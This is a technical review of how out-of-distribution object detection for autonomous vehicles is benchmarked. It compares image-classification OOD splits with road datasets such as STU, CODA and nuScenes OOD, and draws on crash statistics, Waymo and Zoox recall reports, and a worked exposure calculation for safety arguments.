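For safety, the STU team stopped recording whenever another vehicle approached, so the staged scenes can't show a crate that appears suddenly when the car ahead changes lanes. The recording vehicle also never exceeded 50 km/h in these scenes. The staged objects are usually still and intact, whereas real cargo may bounce, slide or break apart, and a live animal, unlike a stuffed one, may run into the road. STU has only two natural sequences, too few to check reliably whether scores on staged objects carry over to objects met in traffic.

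Mosco and colleagues criticise STU for simple scenes, few anomalies and a sensor that differs greatly from those in common training sets. Nekrasov and colleagues consider the sensor difference small, but their results suggest it matters. On anomaly-free STU scenes, Mask4Former-3D's PQ for known classes was 42.8% after training on SemanticKITTI alone and 52.7% after training that included data from similar vehicles. Some false alarms on STU may therefore result from domain shift.

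Mosco and colleagues inserted computer models of furniture and other objects into scans from three existing datasets, removing the points that each object would hide. On the version based on nuScenes, Deep Ensemble scored 18.34% AP in scenes with at most one inserted object, while LIDO scored 6.79%. On STU, LIDO scored higher than Deep Ensemble, so a method's rank on STU may not hold with a different sensor or different objects.

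DriveOSS fills some of STU's gaps with 33 anomaly sequences that include both staged objects and ones met during regular driving. STU has only clear daytime scenes, while DriveOSS also covers night, cloud, rain and snow. Its test set has two sequences for each of these four conditions, too few to separate the effect of snow, for example, from that of the particular objects and streets. Like STU, it uses sequences chosen because they contain anomalies, so its scores can't show how many false alarms a vehicle would raise in a day of ordinary driving.

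## How these collections differ from classification OOD splits

AUROC and FPR95, and the standard way of using them, come from image classification. Researchers train a classifier on one dataset and treat a second dataset, which shares no classes with the first, as out-of-distribution (OOD). In 2022, researchers adapted this design to object detection, and papers on camera detectors still use the resulting benchmark. The design is easy to run and repeat, but its scores leave out every unknown object that the detector misses. The second dataset also differs from the first in both its classes and its kinds of photograph, so a high score is hard to interpret for driving.

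### One label per image

A common small-scale test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images, each labeled with one of ten classes, such as automobile, truck, cat or dog. Researchers train a classifier on part of CIFAR-10, then test it on other CIFAR-10 images, which count as in-distribution (ID), and on images from another dataset, which count as OOD. A method such as maximum softmax probability scores each image, and AUROC or FPR95 measures how well the scores separate the two datasets.

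CIFAR-100 is usually the "near" OOD set for CIFAR-10. Both come from the same collection of small web images, and some CIFAR-100 classes, such as pickup trucks and wolves, look much like CIFAR-10's trucks and dogs. SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs, is a "far" set. Its digits look nothing like CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, but its pictures also differ in colour and sharpness, so a method could separate them from CIFAR-10's without responding to the objects. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, describes the same division for larger images, where near sets are harder to distinguish from the known classes than far sets.

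Results from these tests do not always carry over to other datasets. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that methods developed on CIFAR may not work well on ImageNet, which has many more classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for classifiers, says that papers choose their OOD datasets inconsistently and that some methods are trained or tuned on the OOD data they are later tested on.

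The design also depends on keeping known classes out of the OOD images, which is difficult with ordinary photographs. *In or Out?* found objects of known classes in the OOD test sets for ImageNet, sometimes in the background. A good method treats such an image as in-distribution, and the evaluation counts this as an error. The contamination therefore makes methods look worse than they are, especially the stronger ones.

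### From images to boxes

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) adapted the design to detection in *VOS*. They trained Faster R-CNN either on BDD100K, whose known classes are road users and traffic objects, or on the twenty everyday classes of PASCAL VOC. They took OOD images from COCO, a large set of everyday scenes, and from Open Images, and checked by hand that none showed a known class.

The benchmark that pairs BDD100K with COCO and Open Images scores individual boxes but labels each one according to the image it is in. Boxes above the confidence cut-off count as ID if they are in BDD100K test images and as OOD if they are in COCO or Open Images photographs. Nobody needs to label the objects in those photographs, because any known class the detector predicts there must be wrong. If the detector labels a camel "car", an OOD score should flag the box. A box that labels a patch of sand "car" counts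 the same way, even if the detector misses the camel.

The rule can also mislabel detections in ID images. BDD100K images contain objects outside the known classes, and a detector may, for example, label a rubbish bin "pedestrian". That box counts as ID because it comes from a BDD100K image, so the evaluation treats correctly flagging it as OOD as an error.

Du and colleagues tested a training method called virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) on their benchmark. VOS models the features of each known class as a bell-shaped distribution, draws random samples from it and keeps the least likely ones as "virtual outliers". It then trains the detector to give these outliers high energy and known objects low energy. Its version of the energy score adds a learned weight for each class, which helps when some classes are much more common than others. With BDD100K as the ID set and COCO as the OOD set,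 VOS lowered FPR95 to 44.3%, from 60.1% for the energy score on an ordinary detector. Accuracy on known classes hardly changed.

Scores have since improved a great deal. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) present PLUM, a method that needs no extra training. It measures how far a box's features lie from those of the known classes, using a layer before the parts of the detector that specialise in those classes. They report an FPR95 of 24.4% and an AUROC of 95.1% on the same pair of datasets, and 13.9% and 97.5% with Open Images as the OOD set. The AUROCs could suggest that the problem is nearly solved.

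### What the benchmark leaves out

Montoya and colleagues inspected the OOD photographs and found many known objects that the manual check had missed. They counted 106 images with people or parts of people, 142 with dining tables, and four with other known classes. The dining tables affect only detectors trained on PASCAL VOC, but the people also affect those trained on BDD100K, which has a pedestrian class. The tables were easy to overlook because the annotators had often labelled the cutlery and food instead. As in the ImageNet tests, correctly detecting a person in one of these images counts as an error.

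Images for which a detector returns no boxes are a larger problem. The detector trained on BDD100K returned none for 59% of the Open Images photographs, as mentioned earlier, and 45% of the COCO photographs. For the detector trained on PASCAL VOC, the shares were 27% and 36%, respectively. VOS training reduced all four figures by only three to six percentage points.

PLUM uses the Faster R-CNN released with the benchmark and does not change its boxes. PLUM's AUROC of 97.5% with Open Images is therefore based on 1,312 boxes from about two fifths of the photographs.

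Unlabelled objects in the training images probably cause some of these misses. CIFAR-10 largely avoids this problem because the labelled object usually fills the picture. BDD100K's street images may contain handbags, umbrellas and dogs, which COCO labels but BDD100K does not. A detector trained on BDD100K may therefore have learned to ignore these objects before it is tested on them in COCO photographs.

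### Counting found, mistaken and ignored objects

Montoya and colleagues used the existing box labels in COCO and Open Images to count missed objects. A predicted box matches an unknown object if their IoU exceeds 0.5. The system can find a labelled unknown object and mark it as unknown, find it but give it a known class, or draw no matching box for it.

Let N be the number of labelled unknown objects, F the number found and marked as unknown, and M the number mistaken for a known class. Let W be the number of boxes marked as unknown that do not match a labelled unknown object. The measures are

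unknown recall = F / N,

normalised open-set error = M / N,

unknown precision = F / (F + W).

Open-set researchers already used the first and third measures. They also counted M, but M grows with dataset size, so Montoya and colleagues divided it by N to allow comparisons.

Suppose a dataset has 100 labelled unknown objects. The system marks 15 of them as unknown, labels 25 as known classes and misses 60. It also marks ten other boxes as unknown. Unknown recall is 15%, normalised open-set error is 25% and unknown precision is 15 / 25 = 60%. AUROC would use the scores of the boxes around the 40 detected objects, so the 60 missed objects would not affect it.

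The gap can be much wider in practice. One method, LaRD, compares features from an intermediate layer with those of known training objects. On the Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K, it reached an AUROC of 97.7% with Open Images but identified only 3.4% of the labelled unknown objects. It missed most of them because the detector drew no matching box around about 96% of them, and it mistook almost none for known classes.

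AUROC is a partial guide to these failures. Across all the methods, detectors and datasets, it correlates moderately with the measures of found and mistaken objects, with absolute correlations between 0.56 and 0.70. But Montoya and colleagues found no correlation with unknown precision, so AUROC doesn't indicate how many of the "unknown" boxes contain a real unknown object.

### Near objects are found more often

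Montoya and colleagues also divided the photographs by how closely their contents resemble PASCAL VOC's classes. The near group contains objects such as zebras, which resemble horses, and foxes, which resemble dogs. It also includes spoons and apples, because they are associated with dining tables. The far group contains everything else. For detectors trained on BDD100K, the researchers put all the photographs in a single "farther" group, because the photographs were even less like the training images when compared using CLIP's image features.

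The next table gives results on the COCO photographs. Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 use a score that rises when the class probabilities are uncertain. RT-DETR, a transformer detector, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a box's features lie from the nearest known class. The last column is 100% minus the other two outcomes.

| Detector | Group | Marked as unknown (%) | Mistaken for a known class (%) | No matching box (%) |
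|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Near | 26.1 | 14.3 | 59.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | Far | 11.0 | 8.7 | 80.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | Farther | 3.0 | 2.0 | 95.0 |
| YOLOv8 | Near | 16.5 | 27.2 | 56.3 |
| YOLOv8 | Far | 10.1 | 14.2 | 75.7 |
| YOLOv8 | Farther | 1.7 | 3.9 | 94.4 |
| RT-DETR | Near | 22.8 | 0.9 | 76.3 |
| RT-DETR | Far | 6.6 | 0.7 | 92.7 |
| RT-DETR | Farther | 25.0 | 0.2 | 74.8 |

Averaged over detectors and methods, the systems identified about 14% of the near objects. In the farther group, methods that use the detector's outputs identified about 3% on average, and those that use only its features identified about 9%.

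In image classification, near classes (those that resemble the training classes) are harder to recognize as OOD, because a classifier labels every image and tends to be confident when the image looks familiar. A detector has to draw a box around an object before the OOD score can flag it. An unknown object that resembles a known class, as a zebra resembles a horse, is more likely to get a box but also more likely to be mistaken for that class.

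The comparison between near and far objects is fairly sound because it uses the same detectors. The farther group uses a separate detector, trained on different images with a different list of known classes. The results therefore don't show whether a detector trained on BDD100K misses a pizza because pizzas are unlike anything on a road or because it learned from its training images to draw boxes less readily on everyday objects.

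The choice of detector can strongly affect the results. Contrary to the general trend, RT-DETR finds more of the farther objects than of the far ones. Montoya and colleagues started from a version already trained on COCO, so it had probably learned to find many of the "unknown" objects before it was trained on BDD100K. RT-DETR also accounts for much of the 9% average. Without it, the feature-based methods identify only about 3% to 5% of the farther objects.

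### Unknown object or unfamiliar photograph?

A COCO photograph of a kitchen differs from a BDD100K image in almost everything, including camera and lighting. An OOD score could therefore separate the two using only the dashboard camera's view, regardless of the object in the box. In *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop*, Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2023) argue that existing benchmarks mostly reward methods for detecting this domain shift. They instead drew known and unknown objects from the same test domain and trained the detector on a different one. Existing methods performed much worse in this setup. According to Lee and colleagues, the advantage of VOS also largely disappeared when known and unknown objects both came from COCO.

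Lee and colleagues tested whether their own method, PLUM, had the same problem. For each detection, they placed a box of the same size elsewhere in the image, overlapping no detections. They then measured how well PLUM's scores for these background boxes separated the ID images from the OOD ones. An AUROC of 50% would mean that PLUM could not distinguish the two sets using background alone.

With BDD100K as the ID set, the AUROC from background boxes alone stayed within six points of 50%. Camera and scenery therefore explain little of PLUM's high score there, which is evidence against the strongest version of the criticism. With PASCAL VOC and Open Images, though, the same measure reached 73.5%. The test covers only PLUM, so other scores may depend more on the image's source.

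The size of a box can also affect its score. Lee and colleagues used one cut-off for all boxes on BDD100K, with an overall target of wrongly flagging 5% of known objects. The actual share ranged from 0% to 36.6%, depending on a box's size and whether it touched the edge of the image. Small boxes and boxes at the edge exceeded the target the most. Comparing each box only with known objects of similar size and position narrowed the range to between 2.6% and 5.8%. Small boxes often contain distant objects, so a single FPR95 could hide a high rate of false alarms at long range.

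### Comparing the two designs

The table compares the VOS benchmark with the three road datasets whose construction differs from it most clearly.

| Point of comparison | VOS benchmark | Road datasets |
|---|---|---|
| What has the ID or OOD label | The whole image, and every box in it | Each object, or each lidar point in STU |
| Known and unknown objects in one scene | Never, if the image selection works | Usually |
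| How researchers choose unknown objects | Images without a known class | Hazard and novelty in CODA, rare classes in nuScenes OOD, staged objects in STU |
| Unlabelled unknown objects in training images | Not controlled | Scenes removed in nuScenes OOD, training classes audited for STU, not controlled in CODA |
| Labels needed for unknown objects | None for AUROC and FPR95 | Needed for each object that counts |
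| Domain shift | Comes with every unknown object | Can affect known and unknown objects alike |
| Ratio of known to unknown | Depends on the size of each test set | Follows the recordings in nuScenes OOD, but not in CODA or STU |

When known and unknown objects appear in the same scene, a method can't use differences in recording conditions to tell them apart. In nuScenes OOD, for instance, a stroller and the cars around it share the same sensor, weather and street. Kösel and colleagues criticised camera benchmarks for ignoring such mixed scenes. Their own benchmark doesn't meet all of Caldarella and colleagues' conditions, though, because its training and test scenes come from the same dataset. It therefore provides little evidence of how a method would perform with a new sensor or in a new country.

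CODA and STU often combine new objects with a new domain, since researchers may train a detector on one vehicle's recordings and test it on another's. Familiar objects such as cars then look different too, so a method that flags everything unfamiliar raises many false alarms. The same method would score well on the VOS benchmark, where every box in the unfamiliar images counts as "unknown."

A class list also doesn't account for where an object is. A chair in a COCO living room and a chair in a traffic lane both count as unknown to a BDD100K detector, but only the chair in the lane is a hazard. Many of the benchmark's objects, such as pizzas, seldom matter to a vehicle. CODA's hazard rule avoids this problem, but it is harder to apply consistently than a class list because annotators have to judge which objects could block the vehicle and might disagree.

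AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on the ratio of known to unknown objects, so the ratio is easy to overlook. On BDD100K, Lee and colleagues had 206,339 ID boxes and 2,382 OOD boxes from COCO, a ratio of 87 to 1. With Open Images as the OOD source, it was 157 to 1. These ratios depend on the number of images in each test set and how often the detector draws a box, so they don't measure how often a vehicle would meet an unknown object. The 45-to-1 ratio in nuScenes OOD comes from actual drives, but it covers only nine rare classes.

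### What the classification design does better

Classification OOD splits give researchers more control. They can keep the detector and the known classes fixed and change only the unknown images, for example by replacing zebras with spoons or one photograph collection with another. The comparison between near and far objects depends on this control. Driving logs rarely allow it, because a scene with a stray dog also differs from other scenes in weather, traffic and distances.

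It is also easy to repeat, because Du and colleagues released their image selection, and Montoya and colleagues recorded the image numbers of every revised group in files that others can use to rebuild the groups. The revised benchmark has 7,767 images. Researchers can test a new OOD score on it without a test vehicle. All the methods can use the same boxes, so any difference in their results comes from the score.

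Large photograph collections also contain more examples of rare classes. The animal labels in nuScenes OOD may all come from one animal, whereas COCO and Open Images contain many animals of different species. A developer testing whether a score responds to animals in general would learn more from the photographs, though few of them show a road.

AUROC also has the advantage that it doesn't need complete labels in the VOS benchmark, since every box in an OOD photograph is wrong by definition. Unknown precision counts a box as an error if the system correctly marks an unlabelled object as unknown. Montoya and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of measure. Their open-set measures are also limited by what the annotators chose to label, and everyday photographs contain many small objects that nobody labelled.

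### Do the rankings hold on the road?

The evidence so far suggests that the VOS benchmark does not reliably predict performance on real road objects, so a method chosen for its results on photographs may not do well in traffic. However, most comparisons change several things at once. Maximum softmax probability and the energy score are useful for testing whether the benchmark predicts road performance because researchers have tested both in many settings.

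| Test | Detector | FPR95, softmax (%) | FPR95, energy (%) | AUROC, softmax (%) | AUROC, energy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS benchmark, BDD100K and COCO | Faster R-CNN | 80.9 | 60.1 | 75.9 | 77.5 |
| Same, images with people removed | Faster R-CNN | 77.7 | 64.4 | 80.0 | 72.4 |
| Same, images with people removed | YOLOv8 | 77.1 | 91.1 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Same, images with people removed | RT-DETR | 60.9 | 97.4 | 79.4 | 57.9 |
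| nuScenes OOD | CenterPoint | 44.6 | 73.8 | 88.9 | 82.2 |

Energy does better than softmax on both measures in the original benchmark, but the ranking reverses in nuScenes OOD. This doesn't show that real road objects caused the reversal, because changing the detector is enough to produce it. Softmax also does clearly better with YOLOv8 and RT-DETR on the COCO photographs. Faster R-CNN's class probabilities must sum to 1, whereas the other three detectors score each class separately. This difference may matter more than the kind of unknown object.

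The ranking of OOD scores also changes within the benchmark when the training set changes. In Lee and colleagues' tests with COCO as the OOD set, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 58.0% for the detector trained on PASCAL VOC, far below softmax's 83.2%. For the detector trained on BDD100K, the Mahalanobis distance scored 88.1% and softmax 75.9%. A developer would therefore need to test the scores on the detector the vehicle will use, whichever dataset supplies the unknown objects.

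Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, tested VOS more directly on road objects. They retrained it on nuImages, a labelled camera dataset from the makers of nuScenes, and measured how many unknown objects it found in three sets of real images. RoadObstacle and Lost and Found contain staged obstacles, while RoadAnomaly contains web images of unusual things such as flocks of sheep. For comparison, they took an ordinary detector trained on the same data and counted every box it drew as "unknown".

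| Method | RoadObstacle, recall (%) | RoadObstacle, AP (%) | RoadAnomaly, recall (%) | RoadAnomaly, AP (%) | Lost and Found, recall (%) | Lost and Found, AP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 25.5 | 11.3 | 60.9 | 2.4 | 28.7 | 5.4 |
| VOS | 2.9 | 1.4 | 39.8 | 2.2 | 17.3 | 2.1 |
| SynOE-OD | 85.2 | 47.6 | 57.3 | 25.2 | 64.6 | 29.8 |

VOS found only 16 of the 557 objects in RoadObstacle. Its virtual outliers train the detector to classify boxes but not to draw them around unknown objects. The ordinary detector found more objects than VOS in all three sets, but it made 6,772 false detections on RoadAnomaly, compared with 2,359 for VOS.

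In Montoya and colleagues' tests, Faster R-CNN returned boxes for slightly more of the photographs after VOS training. With the energy score, the share of farther COCO objects it identified rose from 3.0% to 4.7%. The RoadObstacle result therefore doesn't show that VOS training makes a detector miss more objects, and some of the gap may come from differences in detector design or confidence cut-off. Even so, the detector missed 97% of the obstacles in a set of road images despite a good FPR95 on photographs.

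Ilyas and colleagues developed SynOE-OD to find unknown objects. They used an image generator to add unusual objects to nuImages street scenes, either on the road or in place of known objects. Grounding DINO then checked the results and redrew the boxes. The researchers trained an ordinary detector on these images with one extra class for all unknown objects. This raised recall on RoadObstacle to 85.2% and reduced accuracy on known classes by less than two points.

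ChatGPT suggested the list of 90 names for the added objects, and 20 of those objects also appear in the test sets. To check whether this overlap explained the success, Ilyas and colleagues removed those 20 and trained again. AP fell by at most 1.5 points for a detector without text input, so what it had learned also applied to objects outside the reduced list. Grounding DINO, which they also trained this way, lost 3.6 points on Lost and Found, but it lost 4.1 when they removed 20 unrelated objects instead. The smaller variety of training examples probably mattered more than the overlap.

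## What fleet recordings and crash records add

Public test sets contain objects that researchers found in driving logs, held out of training or placed on a road. Crash and recall records show what vehicles hit. They suggest that the objects in crashes differ from those in the test sets, and that an automated vehicle can fail even after its sensors pick up the hazard.

### What vehicles hit on US roads

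The newest US estimates come from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025). From 2018 to 2023, debris contributed to an average of about 53,300 police-reported crashes a year, with 5,467 injuries and 72 deaths. Because national databases don't record whether a crash involved debris, the researchers read 901 Michigan police reports on crashes that might have involved it, calculated the shares that did, and applied them to national counts.

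When introducing STU, Nekrasov and colleagues cite higher casualty figures, about 10,000 injuries and 125 deaths a year, from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Prevalence of Motor Vehicle Crashes Involving Road Debris, United States, 2011-2014* (2016). That older study relied on 132 crash investigations, too few to treat severe crashes separately. The newer study's larger sample showed that debris is less often the cause in severe crashes than in minor ones of the same type, which lowered the estimates of injuries and deaths. The lower estimates therefore don't show that roads became safer.

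The researchers also sorted the debris in 426 of the Michigan reports.

| Type of debris | Examples | Share of debris crashes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle parts | Tires, wheels, bumpers | 28.8 |
| Unknown | "Unknown object" | 20.6 |
| Cargo | Sofas, mattresses, kayaks | 18.7 |
| Tools and building materials | Ladders, lumber, pallets | 8.8 |
| Other | "Large piece of metal" | 8.5 |
| Natural debris | Branches, dirt, dead animals | 7.7 |
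| Road construction materials | Concrete, gravel, rocks | 6.9 |

In a test set with these proportions, more than a quarter of the objects would be vehicle parts, mostly tires. CODA consists mainly of cones and barriers, and about three quarters of the unknown objects in nuScenes OOD are bins, carts and similar items. STU's ladders and surfboard are closer to the cargo in the crash reports. Cones, dogs and strollers are missing from the table because the researchers excluded work zones, live animals and people, so their absence doesn't mean they are harmless. Crash reports also leave out every object that drivers saw in time and avoided.

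STU's staged objects also differ from the debris in these crashes because they mostly lie still. In about 44% of the crashes, a vehicle struck or was struck by something that had fallen from another vehicle or been set in motion by one. A detector has much less time to spot a mattress sliding off a trailer than one lying in the lane, and a single image may not show that the mattress is moving.

The older study found that debris crashes were about four times as likely as other crashes to happen on Interstate highways, where traffic is fast. STU's slow staged drives and 50-metre limit make it a poor match for these crashes.

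Detecting an object does not guarantee a safe response. Crashes in which a driver first avoided an object, usually by swerving, made up 11% of debris crashes but 49% of the deaths. They caused about six deaths per thousand crashes, compared with 0.8 when a vehicle and debris collided. These figures overstate the danger of swerving, since a successful swerve produces no crash report. They still show why false detections matter, because a vehicle that swerves around an obstacle that isn't there could cause a crash.

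### Recalls of automated vehicles

US manufacturers must report safety defects to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Recall reports from the driverless taxi operators Waymo and Zoox describe failures involving unusual objects and situations. The companies write these reports themselves and give few technical details. In the four full Waymo reports discussed here, the field for the cause of the defect is blank or marked as not reported.

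On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo taxi hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo lists four conditions for such a collision:

1. The pole stands within the road boundaries, and the map shows no hard road edge around it.
2. The perception system gives the pole a low "damage score".
3. The vehicle's intended path runs through the pole.
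4. Nothing else nearby would make the vehicle steer clear.

The system must have detected the pole in some form, since it gave the pole a score. Waymo doesn't define the score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. A benchmark that checks only whether a box overlaps the pole could count this case as a success. Waymo changed both the software and the map.

NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo over 22 incidents, including 17 crashes (*ODI Resume*, 2024). In a later letter, NHTSA wrote that several vehicles had hit clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid. Waymo's resulting recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covers seven collisions with chains or gates that NHTSA had identified and nine more that Waymo disclosed. It attributes them to how the system detected the object or how it responded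 to the detection, without specifying which applied to each collision.

Anyone building a test set needs to know whether a failure came from the detector or the planner. A chain across a driveway returns few lidar points, and a box around it is mostly empty space, so chains could be a hard test for a detector. But if the detector found the chain and the planner failed to stop the car, adding chains to a detection benchmark would not expose the fault.

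Waymo had installed improved software on all affected vehicles by the end of December 2024 and reported that it greatly reduced the likelihood of such collisions. In June 2025, one of its cars touched a chain in a Los Angeles parking lot at 2 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, but a single collision is compatible with a large reduction. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reported that NHTSA closed the investigation the next month, citing the two recalls. *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* gives the final count as 367 reports, 109 of them crashes, with one injury. The total combines incidents involving objects with traffic violations, and is given without the distance driven.

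In two other Waymo recalls, the failure came after detection. According to an NHTSA recall notice, the software in one could wrongly predict the movement of a towed vehicle. The other, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), followed an incident on a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. The vehicle detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but still drove into it.

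Some of the most common objects in CODA are found in construction zones. In May 2026, seven Waymo vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed freeway lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to the system failing to recognize the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. CODA labels each cone with a separate box, but a system that detected every cone could still make this mistake if it didn't recognize that together they close the lane.

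The two Zoox recalls point more clearly to a perception failure. In June 2026, an empty Zoox taxi entered a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, braked hard and stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) attributes this to software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, which has no fixed edges to draw a bounding box around.

The earlier Zoox recall involved a person, a class included in almost every driving dataset. In May 2025, an e-scooter rider hit a stopped Zoox taxi and fell beside it. The taxi began to move but didn't touch the rider. Zoox explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that a vehicle could lose track of a person lying right next to it if the vehicle was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second.

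Only the two Zoox reports attribute the failure mainly to detection, and one of those concerns tracking a person over time. Seven recalls are too few to show what share of failures begin in detection, and they cover only defects that two companies decided to report. They do show that detecting a high share of rare objects would not have prevented some of these failures.

### Recordings chosen for rare situations

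CODA and OpenAD score single frames, so they can't test whether a system would lose track of a person it had already detected. Huang and colleagues, in their survey of 78 road-safety datasets, note that researchers who work with images usually call an object anomalous because its class is unfamiliar, while those who work with video often mean unusual movement or behaviour. A car that cuts across four lanes would be an anomaly only because of how it moves.

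COOOL (Challenge of Out-of-Label, 2024) uses more than 200 dashcam videos of road hazards. Entrants must detect when the driver reacts, identify the hazard and describe it. The challenge therefore tests timing, which is impossible with single images. However, a driver's reaction is an imperfect label, since people may react late or not at all.

Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset (2025) contains about 4,000 short segments, chosen to show situations that occur in less than 0.03% of daily driving. Models receive images from eight cameras and must predict the vehicle's path. Human raters judged several possible paths for each test situation, and a model scores well if its path is close to one they rated highly. The score depends on the path, so a model isn't penalised for ignoring a harmless bag at the roadside. However, a low score doesn't show whether the model missed the hazard or detected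 it but predicted a poor path.

The 0.03% also doesn't show how often any particular hazard, such as fallen cargo, occurs. Because the dataset was selected for these rare situations, a model's failure rate on it can't be used as its failure rate in ordinary traffic.

Nekrasov and colleagues name TOR4D and Rare4D as the only earlier datasets with real lidar recordings for testing road anomalies, but both are proprietary. Outsiders can't run new methods on the same scenes, or check which objects the datasets contain, how the owners chose them, whether similar objects appeared unlabelled in training, or whether the labels are correct. OSIS, an open-set method from the same work as these datasets, did poorly on anomalous objects in later camera tests, according to Nekrasov and colleagues. Without the original data, outsiders can't easily tell how much of that is due to the method and how much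 to the change of sensor and test.

### ExceptionDrive: editing a hazard into a real scene

Recordings of rare situations have no control, so if a planner brakes for a fallen tree, nobody knows what it would have done on the same road without the tree. *ExceptionDrive* provides this comparison by adding hazards to real nuScenes images. A planner processes both the original and the edited scene with the same navigation command and driving history, so any change in its path should come from the edit.

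The researchers defined 21 tasks, including a collapsed road surface and a pedestrian who emerges from behind an obstruction. They combined each task with each of 850 nuScenes scenes, for 17,850 combinations. A vision-language model kept the 3,446 combinations in which the hazard would fit the road and wrote instructions for an image editor. A second automatic review left 3,181 edited scenes. The researchers checked 168 of these by hand and accepted 163.

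The benchmark is broader than CODA or STU because many of its tasks concern traffic conflicts rather than unfamiliar objects. About 17% of the scenes have road-surface hazards, and 9% have conflicts at intersections.

The original driver's path may run straight through the added hazard, so it can't serve as the correct answer. Instead, the researchers mark a hazard region on the ground for each scene and set a required safe distance from it, d_safe. The "unsafe rate" is the share of scenes in which the area swept by the vehicle enters the region. The main measure, hazard clearance compliance (HCC), also takes distance into account:

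HCC = mean of (1 − u) × min(d / d_safe, 1),

where u is 1 if the vehicle enters the region and 0 otherwise, and d is its smallest distance from the region. Suppose the safe distance is 2 metres. One path enters the region, another passes at 1 metre and a third at 3 metres. The unsafe rate is 33%, and HCC is (0 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 50%.

The table gives the results for all seven planners. The last column is HCC divided by the share of paths that stayed out of the region, which shows how much of the required distance those paths kept on average.

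| Planner | Unsafe rate (%) | HCC (%) | Average change in path | HCC among paths that stayed out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1 | 21.0 | 1.57 | 96 |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9 | 19.6 | 2.20 | 93 |
| LightEMMA | 79.5 | 18.7 | 1.68 | 91 |
| VAD | 80.3 | 13.9 | 1.68 | 70 |
| AutoVLA | 81.9 | 10.4 | 1.97 | 57 |
| OmniDrive | 83.4 | 9.5 | 1.40 | 57 |
| DrivoR | 92.1 | 4.9 | 1.25 | 62 |

Every planner entered the hazard region in more than three quarters of the scenes. The planners' paths changed after the edit by an average of 1.25 to 2.20 (presumably metres), but often in the wrong direction or by too little. Impromptu VLA changed its path the most but was not the safest.

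It is less clear how often the planners avoided a hazard because they recognized it. ST-P3's paths kept almost the full safe distance whenever they stayed out of the region. Some of these paths may have been clear of it before the edit, for instance because the vehicle was already stopping or turning. The main results don't include the unsafe rate for paths from the original scenes, which would show how many.

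Each planner also made only one prediction from recorded data, whereas a real vehicle updates its plan as it approaches. An unsafe rate of 78% therefore doesn't mean that 78% of these situations would end in a crash. The edits could also leave visual traces that affect the predicted path, although the hand check suggests that obvious errors are uncommon.

A further experiment suggests that seeing a hazard and choosing a response are partly separate problems. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose an acceptable driving strategy from five options in 51.9% of cases. Accuracy rose to 70.7% when it received, along with the images, another model's short record of the hazard and recommended strategy, produced from the same images. The share of responses that were not cautious enough fell from 45.5% to 29.2%. The improvement may come partly from the recommendation rather than from a better description of the hazard.

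### What a test score can support in a safety argument

A developer who relies on an out-of-distribution detector for safety, for example to slow the vehicle when an unknown object appears ahead, has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A score on a corner-case dataset provides only part of the evidence.

ISO 21448 (2022), the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise because a system isn't good enough for the situation, even though nothing has broken. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers are expected to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and to look for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptably low.

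A detector may not have been trained to recognise strollers, but a developer who tests it on CODA already knows that strollers are a hazard. Public datasets are therefore most useful for testing known hazards. One missed stroller disproves a claim that the system detects every stroller within 30 metres, and repeating the test shows whether new software fixes the miss. Finding unknown hazards requires new driving, ideally in places and conditions that the developer hasn't already searched.

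Waymo's June 2026 software addressed the construction-zone failures the company knew about, and its taxis returned to freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the taxis were involved in eleven more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, without collisions or injuries. Waymo recalled all 4,488 vehicles and stopped freeway trips. The recall came days after California had barred the taxis from its freeways, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Any tests the June software passed did not establish that the remaining risk was low.

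The missing quantity is exposure, meaning how often a vehicle meets the hazard. Let λ be the number of encounters per kilometre with a dangerous object that the ordinary detector fails to handle. Let q be the probability that the OOD detector flags such an object in time, and a the probability that the vehicle then responds safely. The rate of unhandled encounters is

r = λ(1 − qa).

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is one per 100,000 kilometres, q is 0.6 and a is 0.9. Then r is 0.46 per 100,000 kilometres, or about one every 217,000 kilometres. If λ is ten times higher, r is too, even though the test score is the same. Neither CODA nor STU can provide λ, because their creators selected scenes that contain rare objects.

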